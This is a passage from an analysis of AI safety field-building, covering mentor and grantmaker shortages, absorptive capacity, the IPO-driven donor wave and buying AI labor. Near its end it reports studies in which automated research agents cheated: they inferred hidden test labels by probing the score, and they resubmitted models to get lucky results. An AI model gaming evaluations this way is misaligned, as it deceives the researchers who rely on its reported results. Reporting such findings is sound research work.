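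Programs are also poor at predicting who will do well. MATS (2026) compared several cohorts' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them afterwards. (Admitted fellows are a narrow group, which makes any such relation harder to detect.)

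Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts as the program grew. If the extra places had gone to much weaker people, the ratings should have fallen, unless mentors judge fellows against others in their cohort. Many rejected applicants are probably about as good as many of those accepted. Stricter selection is therefore unlikely to raise q by much, while adding places might bring in people of similar quality.

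### What happens to the fellows

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical programs in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support newcomers to the field, estimate about 2,000 fellows in research and 300 in other work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The field had only about 600 technical researchers in the September 2025 count.

MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also put the share at around 80 percent among 647 people who had listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn.

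These percentages can't describe full-time jobs for the class of 2026. If 80 percent of 2,000 research fellows found such jobs, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than the entire 2025 count. Even if the field already had 3,000 people, it would grow by over 50 percent. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, puts the growth of working research talent at 25 percent a year. At that rate, a technical field of 600 that loses 10 percent of its people a year would have to hire about 210, or roughly one for every ten research fellows. Growth may have sped up since then, but it would have to be several times as fast to employ most of the fellows.

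Selection effects explain some of the gap. Clay's sample leaves out people who don't mention their fellowship online, and he judged quickly and informally who counted as working in AI safety. About 11 percent of his sample had gone on to another fellowship, so adding up graduates across programs counts some people twice. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 83 to 100 percent of respondents in each cohort reported working at an AI safety organization. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

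"Working in AI safety" also doesn't always mean having a job with a supervisor. MATS followed 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety. But of all 36, 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing doctorates, and only 6 percent had joined technical safety organizations. Another 17 percent had not found work.

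Programs that employers run themselves seem to place more people. The Anthropic Fellows program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. Fellows work with Anthropic researchers for four months, so before hiring them the company can judge how much supervision they will need.

Nobody has published a figure for q, the share of trainees who become able to supervise others. The nearest figures are guesses by mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program, who thought 41 percent of 56 fellows could get an offer from a company's safety team and 16 percent could found a research organization. A value of 0.3 lies between the two, though mentors may overrate people they have just trained.

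Some of what a fellowship provides also adds nothing to the supply of researchers. In the alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to the field's effective labor, but a better résumé may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets the job.

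### Evidence that something else is scarce

Some of MATS's figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied, and together they wanted 223 fellows, while MATS had planned for 80. It accepted 38 mentors and ended up with 77 fellows, because some mentors took fewer than it offered them and it couldn't bring in enough replacements. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors.

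As MATS has grown, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen:

| MATS cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Typical cohort in 2026 | about 100 | about 120 | 1.2 |

The summer 2025 numbers come from MATS's website, and the last row comes from its account of the 2026 selection. Mentors increased more than fourfold while fellows barely doubled, so the number of fellows per mentor fell. If mentors' time were the scarcest input, MATS would presumably give each mentor as many fellows as they could handle. Part of the fall may be because some mentors share fellows, and newer mentors may want fewer.

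Not every volunteer would be a good mentor. Twelve advisers rated the mentor applicants for winter 2024–25. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some with scores between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. But it set these thresholds partly to end up with 80 fellows, so they don't show how many of the 49 rejected applicants would have been good mentors.

Money was certainly a limit in the winter of 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It had just cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people. Another grant then would have produced more trainees within months.

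The supply of mentors for part-time projects has also grown quickly. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 that autumn, when it expected over 200 participants, or about two and a half per project. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, although it had added biosecurity. SPAR can grow this fast partly because it asks less of mentors. They choose to give between two and ten hours a week, and SPAR typically looks for people with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow. Someone who was a junior last year may therefore qualify as a mentor this year, which makes T very short for this kind of supervision.

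Zurek says many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is another difficulty for the mentor explanation. For governance programs, she thinks this may mean that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. Her data on this are unpublished. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which programs lacked the capacity to accept "near misses" who would have fit well.

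Both can be true, because programs run out of different things. The number of people a program can train is roughly

trained = min(mentor places, funded places, suitable applicants)

More mentors would help only the programs that are short of them. MATS ran out of funded places in 2023–24, and a program with little-known mentors may attract too few suitable candidates, or may reject suitable ones because its selection process misses them.

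The difference between short and long supervision probably explains most of the remaining conflict with the hiring managers. A researcher may happily give two fellows a few hours a week for ten weeks, knowing that the arrangement will end. Managing two permanent employees takes years and includes finding them new projects when the old ones fail. If this explanation is right, the field has plenty of mentoring capacity for a newcomer's first few months but far too little for the years that follow. Another short fellowship would then mostly add to the number of people competing for jobs.

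MATS has tried to close part of this gap with a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives fellows longer to become independent. About three-quarters of them continue into it. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. That could increase the number of beginners by half without larger cohorts, but each beginner will still need a supervisor afterwards.

### Research managers

A research manager takes over the parts of supervision that don't require a leading researcher. MATS tried the role in 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. Every week, a MATS staff member asked each of Perez's fellows how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed and whether they had feedback for him, then sent him a written summary. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins.

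Other mentors reported smaller benefits from the role. In the following cohort, the median mentor reported getting 10 percent more done and gaining four productive hours over the program. A mentor who spends two hours a week on each of three fellows uses 60 hours in ten weeks, so four hours is a saving of about 7 percent. If research managers let seniors take on 10 percent more juniors without losing quality, m would rise from 2 to 2.2 in the model, and growth from 10 to 12 percent a year.

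Even so, the role may pay for itself. The median mentor valued the service at $3,000 and the median fellow at $1,000, so a mentor and three fellows would together value it at $6,000. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* is by a researcher who managed six research groups at once in another program, MARS. Six groups of that size would value the service at $36,000 a round, equivalent to a salary of $144,000 if the manager worked year-round. This estimate is very rough because the valuations are self-reported and the two programs may use managers differently.

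Research managers should also be easier to recruit than mentors. Good ones don't have to be great researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd. They need management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with the research. The role is still hard to fill, partly because people who care about AI risk tend to want to do research themselves. A funder could offer managers better pay without drawing on the small group of people able to lead alignment projects.

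Some organizations give research managers more responsibility. *Open Position*, a 2026 advertisement from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a manager who would be the main source of regular support for researchers who have no line manager. That can work for people who already know what to study. It seems riskier for beginners, who most need help choosing a problem. Choosing well was perhaps the most important and elusive skill that Teichman's interviewees described.

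### Experienced people from other fields

Recruiting people who already know how to do research adds seniors without waiting for juniors to grow up. If E such people arrive each year, the model becomes

dS/dt = (q × m / T − δ) × S + E

In a field of 100 seniors that grows by 10 percent a year, ten experienced entrants double the growth rate. They need some mentoring, but much less for each senior produced. A place occupied by a junior produces q / T seniors a year, which is 0.1 in the first example. If an experienced researcher needs six months to learn the field and has a 60 percent chance of becoming a senior, the same place produces 1.2 seniors a year, twelve times as many. Even if this guess is four times too high, a funder should be willing to pay a good deal more per trainee to attract experienced people.

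Teichman's interviewees said that AI companies mostly move their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, into the jobs that turn safety research into working products. These jobs usually require years of software experience, which a three-month fellowship can't provide. Nonprofits have no comparable pool of staff, so they have to persuade people to leave established careers, often for lower pay.

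How long such people need to adapt is uncertain. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles within weeks. A reader replied that this was doubtful without a lot of individual mentoring. Research presumably takes longer to learn than generalist work, though a machine learning scientist who changes topic has much less to learn than a lawyer who becomes a research manager.

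Most fellowships still attract younger people. Almost half of the MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24 were students, and 28 percent had a doctorate or were working on one. Zurek concludes that new talent programs would do the most good by targeting more senior people or gaps in existing programs. The MATS data support her on the first point, since graduates of another program for beginners would compete for the same jobs.

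### Supervision at universities

Universities already employ thousands of people whose job includes training researchers, so a foundation that pays for a doctoral student doesn't also have to find and pay a full-time supervisor. University groups can also be large enough to more than make up for the longer training. If a professor supervises six students for five years each, with q and δ as before, growth is 0.3 × 6 / 5 − 0.1, or 26 percent a year.

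When the NIH budget doubled, laboratories grew but papers per postdoc didn't fall significantly, which is somewhat reassuring about larger groups. But those postdocs had already finished their doctorates, and most of their supervisors were experts in their laboratory's subject. A machine learning professor may know little about which safety problems matter, and may steer students toward whatever conferences reward.

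Employers also find it hard to judge candidates trained by professors. One of Teichman's interviewees complained that every professor calls their students brilliant, whereas a reference from a known safety researcher carries weight. MATS suggests that mentors write structured evaluations of fellows' independence, research judgment and speed. Professors could do the same for their students, although employers would need time to learn whose evaluations to trust.

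A safety researcher could advise students jointly with their professors and help only with what the professors can't provide. At two hours a month per student, twenty students would take up about a quarter of the researcher's working time. Students who started a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish in 2031.

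## Absorptive capacity: grantmakers, managers and founders

Before a lab can hire anyone with a donor's money, a grantmaker has to choose the lab, a director has to plan the work, and operations staff have to arrange contracts, payroll and office space. When these people run out of time, the money stays unspent, even if good researchers are available.

The time these people have helps to determine a field's absorptive capacity. To define that limit exactly, write v(G) for the value of the last dollar when yearly grants total G, and b for the lowest value per dollar that the funder accepts. Absorptive capacity is then the amount A for which

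v(A) = b

A therefore depends on the funder as well as the field, so two funders who agree on the facts about a field can still disagree about whether it is full. If output grows as spending to the power 0.3, the exponent Cook and Corlouer use, the value of an extra dollar falls as G^−0.7, and a funder who halves b has 2.7 times as much room for grants.

The term also has two older meanings. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced it to management research around 1990 to mean a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. A lab can be very good at this and still have no use for another $10 million. In research on foreign aid, absorptive capacity is how much aid a country can use effectively before it runs short of administrators, skilled workers and infrastructure. This is much closer to the meaning here, but aid economists often look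 for the point where more aid achieves nothing, and a philanthropist who has other options for the money should stop well before then.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms build their ability to learn through their own earlier research. Similarly, a field's past spending can raise the amount of money it can use each year. Even a charity that hands out cash has to prepare for growth. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households by phone, raised funds this year for a supply chain that could provide many more phones (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

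Suppose funders have $10 billion for a field that can absorb $2 billion a year. Spending it all would take five years. If some early grants pay for training grantmakers and starting organizations, and capacity grows by 50 percent a year as a result, it would take just over three years.

### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. He says they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The $566 million of listed giving in 2025 comes to between $9 million and $19 million per grantmaker. If the number of grantmakers didn't change, the giving expected in 2026 would raise this to between $31 million and $62 million.

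The number of grantmakers is growing. Zurek reports that Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. She suspects the teams couldn't have grown much faster without losing quality, but stresses that this is a guess and that neither funder has said so.

The technical team's grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team judged that impact per dollar stayed about the same. With an exponent of 0.3 and nothing else changing, average impact per dollar should have fallen by 58 percent. One explanation is that good projects were already waiting for someone to evaluate them. However, the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced many results. Other funders' spending also didn't grow as fast as the team's.

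The strongest public case for hiring more grantmakers is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving. He expects a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Creating a new organization takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants, because a grantmaker has to identify a gap, find a founder and help the project get started. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to free up staff for this work.

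Muehlhauser was writing a job advertisement, so he had a reason to emphasize the shortage. In support, he says that his organization regularly hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and that it had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied. 80,000 Hours also warns, in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, that much of the new money may take years to deploy. Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the guide draws on interviews with Coefficient staff, so the warning isn't independent evidence.

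Without the extra grantmaker, Muehlhauser says, the money usually sits in an account for another year. If that delay makes the $30 million of research 10 percent less valuable, even after investment returns, the hire is worth $3 million, far more than a salary. The OpenAI Foundation's advertisement for its first grantmaker in AI model safety, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, offered $220,000 to $300,000. The hire would be worth more than that even if the delay reduced the research's value by only 2 percent. If the backlog doesn't clear before transformative AI arrives, the hire is worth the full $30 million. A funder has to subtract the value of what the person would have done otherwise, which could be large if they are an experienced researcher.

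### Is grantmakers' time really the limit?

The writer Scott Alexander was unconvinced. In the comments, he named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million and do more good than harm with it. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two, and that they direct millions of dollars using fairly simple judgments. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needs so many more full-time staff.

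Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be looking for other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. Its next project may be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. Or Coefficient's staff may not have had time to look at its latest request. Only the second case suggests that the field has reached its absorptive capacity for that funder. The third suggests a shortage of grantmakers. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each case is. Figures on how many requests are waiting, and on how rejected projects did with other funders' money, would be better evidence than either man's impressions.

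Another commenter divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. At around ten people per organization, each grantmaker would handle about three organizations, which doesn't sound like much work. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. The reply is right about new organizations, but the commenter's point still applies to renewals. If reviewing an established grantee takes as much time as the ratio implies, funders could free up staff time by checking those grantees less.

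A participant in the same discussion had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. A mistaken grant wastes researchers' time as well as money if it draws several of them into a poor project for two years, so how much checking funders should drop depends partly on how scarce those researchers are.

People also disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a career to move into after becoming an expert in a field, while Muehlhauser says that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university. He names four such hires on his own team who all moved large sums within 18 months. But he can take on only so many beginners before he needs more experienced managers to supervise them, and labs face the same limit.

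### Operations staff and founders

A lab that receives a grant still needs people to administer it. According to Zurek, outsiders can usually do jobs such as finance and legal work, but program and talent management usually require knowing the field. Senior people, such as a head of operations or a chief of staff, seem to be the hardest to find. Without them, a lab may be unable to expand, so filling one such post could allow it to hire several researchers.

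The evidence for this is thin. It comes from unpublished data, a few interviews (including five that Zurek conducted with senior operations professionals), and several forum posts from April 2026 about how hard such jobs are to fill. She has also heard that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Some rejected applicants doubt this. One argued under Muehlhauser's post that an organization is not short of talent if it gets even one qualified applicant and leaves the job open. That argument is fair where "fit" means little more than knowing the right people, but less so for a head of operations whose mistakes could stop a whole lab from getting paid.

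When hiring finance and operations managers, labs often have to choose between people who are committed but inexperienced and experienced managers with little interest in AI risk. Higher pay should help more with these roles than with senior alignment researchers, because thousands of companies already train people for them.

The evidence on founders is weaker still. Zurek found only anecdotes and arguments from vague information, and no incubator that had published anything about a lack of promising candidates. She suspects the field could use more founders, but thinks it may instead have enough founders and too little support. A shortage of leaders could also be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take over a lab out of duty when nobody else will. MATS reports that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni had started AI safety organizations, so training programs do produce founders,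 although this figure doesn't measure how many of those organizations did well.

Muehlhauser also considers founders a bottleneck, but thinks grantmakers can ease it by spending more time searching for them. Much of Coefficient Giving's success so far has come from people outside its immediate networks. If that continues, the shortage of founders is partly due to grantmakers having too little time to search.

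New organizations can't absorb much of the money at first. Zurek guesses that a few tens of AI safety organizations start each year. If thirty of them each spent $2 million in their first year, they would absorb $60 million, or about 5 percent of the increase in listed giving between 2025 and 2026. Most of the rest has to go to existing organizations or to a few very large new ones.

### The next wave of donors

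Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* what this could mean for charity. The company has put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a donation program, in which the company adds one share for each share they pledge, or three for longer-serving staff. The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

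| Source of money | Approximate value | When it can reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | For most shares, spring 2027 or later |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
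| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Already giving |

The dates for employees and founders come from lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a set period after an offering. Lock-ups last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though they could end sooner if the company's results are well timed. After that, employees may leave their donations in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction immediately but never require them to pass the money on. The founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom, and their pledges aren't legally binding.

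Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Suppose, as a guess, that each year employees give away a tenth of their $76 billion, and a tenth of those donations goes to AI safety. The field would receive $760 million a year, about 40 percent of all the listed giving expected in 2026. At $30 million per grantmaker, placing it would take 25 more grantmakers, and the world has only 30 to 60. Funders have a few months to hire them before the lock-ups end. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Pollard that deploying philanthropic capital is hard.

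The money could also shrink before anyone spends it. Between the Thursday of the debut and the following Monday, the estimated combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. Canelakes calculates that it would be about $136 billion at the $83 offer price. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An organization that doubles its staff in expectation of gifts from Anthropic employees is betting on the share price, the kind of bet that went bad with FTX.

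The OpenAI Foundation is the best available test of how fast a new funder can move. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is still less than 1 percent of its assets a year, compared with the 10 percent Ransohoff assumed in her projection.

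The OpenAI Foundation did this with very few people. In June, it was still looking for an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In August, it called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. So a small staff can commit a billion dollars quickly, which is some evidence against Muehlhauser's view.

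Much of the money the foundation has announced went to other fields, however. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million given to universities and nonprofits for scientific datasets, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 community organizations that will share $50 million. Medicine has many large institutions that can take a big grant, and local charities can use a few hundred thousand dollars without a new research plan. AI safety has fewer organizations of either kind. In June, the foundation was finalizing over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience but hadn't paid them. That sum also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on children. The foundation was still advertising for its first model safety grantmaker in September, the month the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board.

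Governments provide less money and have their own staffing problems. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, TNW reports. The first 60 grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project average £450,000. At that average, a public program would need well over a thousand grants to give away as much as Coefficient Giving expects to in a year.

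### Placing money with less staff time

Some people think that funders should respond to so much money by paying for results, for example through prizes, instead of hiring more grantmakers to choose recipients in advance. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. In 2004, the American defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a self-driving car that could cross a desert course. Every entry failed, but when DARPA doubled the prize the next year, five vehicles finished, and members of the leading teams later started Google's self-driving car project.

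One proposal for AI safety combines a prize of at least $100 million with smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for results such as reproducing a paper's main claim. The bounties look more promising. A large prize needs a goal that judges can check, such as a car finishing a course, and AI safety has no obvious equivalent. A test used as a substitute would reward teams for passing it, whether or not their systems were safe. Judges would also need the same expertise as grantmakers, though they would only have to evaluate teams that had produced something.

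The spending that prizes attract is also less of an advantage than it seems. Having 26 teams together spend ten times the prize is a bargain for the funder if they bring people and money from outside the field. But if the teams are made up of existing safety researchers, 25 of them have used scarce labor on losing entries. Small labs without savings couldn't afford to enter.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a specification. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them. A similar commitment could pay part of the price when AI companies buy safety tools or outside audits. But the first vaccines to qualify were already far along in development when the donors made their promise,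 and everyone knew what a working vaccine would do. Writing an equally clear specification for a tool that detects deception in a model may require most of the research the commitment was meant to fund.

Regranting gives people outside a foundation their own budgets to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators do something similar. If one of them moves $5 million in six weeks, the annual rate is about $40 million, similar to what Muehlhauser expects from a full-time hire. Regranting therefore may not save much time per dollar, but it brings in people who would never take a permanent job. It is better suited to evaluating existing applications than to creating new organizations, which Muehlhauser says will occupy most of the staff his team adds. Part-time evaluators may also lack private information about applicants. A commenter on his post suggested starting many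 people on very small budgets and raising the budgets of those who choose well, which would train grantmakers as well as distribute money.

Funders could also copy the start-up investor Y Combinator, which gives each company it accepts the same $500,000 deal and decides within weeks. But giving away $1 billion a year in grants of that size would require 2,000 recipients a year, and people start only a few dozen AI safety organizations in that time.

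The quickest way to fund more safety research is to make larger grants to organizations that have done well. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research $36.6 million, more than the $30 million Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct in a year. Larger grants require no new institutions, but most of the money goes to labs that funders already know, and those labs may then have to hire faster than their managers can handle.

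### Where money is still scarce

People who work on advocacy often object that claims of too much money apply to technical research and not to their work. Good Ventures, the private foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient Giving, can't pay for election campaigns and can support lobbying only within tight limits. It has also chosen to stop funding some kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

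That fits the definition of absorptive capacity, and a group's capacity can differ by donor. A lobbying group may be able to use plenty of an individual's money but none of a foundation's. The objection seems right for now, and it may also hold for some training programs and for projects outside the funders' usual networks.

It is less clear whether advocacy would stay short of money for long. Public First Action, a bipartisan campaign for AI safeguards, received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to Canelakes. Groups that want to stop AI companies from building more powerful systems are unlikely to get similar gifts. Zurek cites unpublished data suggesting that experienced political operators are scarce, so advocacy groups could also run into hiring limits. But they can spend large sums on advertising with few staff.

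Critics also complain that few governance grantmakers have worked in advocacy. A grantmaker told Zurek that such experience teaches less than one would think, because even advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. If so, funders will also struggle to tell which advocacy grants meet their standard, and may turn down good ones.

Anthropic employees' new wealth won't automatically fund the lobbying that foundations can't. Shares they have moved into a donor-advised fund generally can't go to lobbying groups. Employees who want to support lobbying will have to keep some shares out of these funds, giving up the tax deduction and probably the company's match on those shares.

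## Buying AI labor instead of hiring people

A funder who can't find enough people to hire can buy AI labor instead. A lab with an account at an AI company can have a hundred copies of a model working within days. The copies need a good briefing but no training period, and the lab can stop paying for them at any time, so adjustment costs are close to zero. Safety researchers use such a small part of the world's computing that their purchases hardly affect its price. Doubling a budget for AI labor therefore buys about twice as much of it, while doubling the payroll in the earlier wage example bought 26 percent more researchers.

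The price of a given task also falls as models improve. If it halved every year, for example, $10 million would buy eight times as much work in three years as it does today. A salary budget normally loses buying power over the same period.

Buying AI labor therefore turns money into labor quickly and almost proportionally. How much research that labor produces depends on what people still have to do.

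### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe a mix of two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses one for computing power and research labor, and the same form works for people and AI systems:

E = [a × H^ρ + (1 − a) × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

E is research effort. H is human work and M is AI work, both in researcher-years, and a is the weight of human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage rise in the ratio of AI to human work when AI labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to people. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a lab can replace one with the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so adding more of one soon achieves little without more of the other.

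Suppose a field has 100 researchers and a is 0.5:

| People | AI researcher-years | Research effort, close substitutes (σ = 5) | Research effort, strong complements (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 148 | 121 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 505 | 126 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,340 | 126 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 570 | 251 |

The last column could describe a field in which people have to check every result before anyone relies on it. The 100 reviewers are almost fully occupied at 200 AI researcher-years, and adding another 9,800 AI researcher-years raises research effort by only 4 percent. Doubling the number of reviewers doubles research effort. If AI and human labor are close substitutes, the same doubling adds 13 percent.

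A foundation that wants to divide its budget well needs to know which column it is in. When the weights are equal, the best ratio of AI to human work is the ratio of their prices to the power σ:

M / H = (price of human work / price of AI work)^σ

Suppose an hour of human work costs ten times as much as an hour of AI work. If the two are close substitutes, a lab should buy 100,000 hours of AI work for each human hour, so nearly all its money goes to AI. If they are strong complements, it should buy 1.8 hours of AI work for each human hour, which takes 15 percent of its budget. If AI work then becomes ten times cheaper, that share falls to 3 percent. So when human and AI work are strong complements, cheaper AI is a reason to spend a larger share of the budget on people.

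The ceiling can rise, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that complement each other. In that model, better AI technology gets more research work out of each unit of computing, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Call that share s. If AI labor is plentiful on all the other tasks and people concentrate on their own, research effort approaches

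E = H × s^(−1/(1−σ))

This example again uses σ = 0.25 and starts with 100 people who do every task themselves and produce 100 units. If AI systems take over half the tasks, the ceiling on output is 252 units. It is 635 if they take over three-quarters and about 2,150 if they take over nine-tenths. More copies of the same model can't raise the ceiling, but a model that can do one more kind of task will.

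### What AI systems did in 2026

Some of the most direct tests come from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker, less accurate one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak teacher and a properly supervised strong model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

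The agents made much more progress than the two researchers but weren't much cheaper. The researchers' time cost about $16,800 if both worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study.

But when the team applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented it poorly. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They also worked out some hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

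In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known model faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). A team of five agents had up to 48 hours for each fault. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip and had to improve several benchmarks without making the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

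For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had two advantages. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky.

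Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, although assigning each agent a different broad direction had helped a lot in the earlier study. The newer agents began with a shared review of the literature, which may have replaced that guidance.

Most of this work was on small models. In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten faults in the study, while full training must address many others. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more careful and fits the evidence better.

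Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Mathematics is a comparable case with much stronger checks. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so a computer can verify every step. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed a human "project manager" for the whole job. In 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (word fragments). Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, so nobody had to read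 the proof line by line.

### Checking the work

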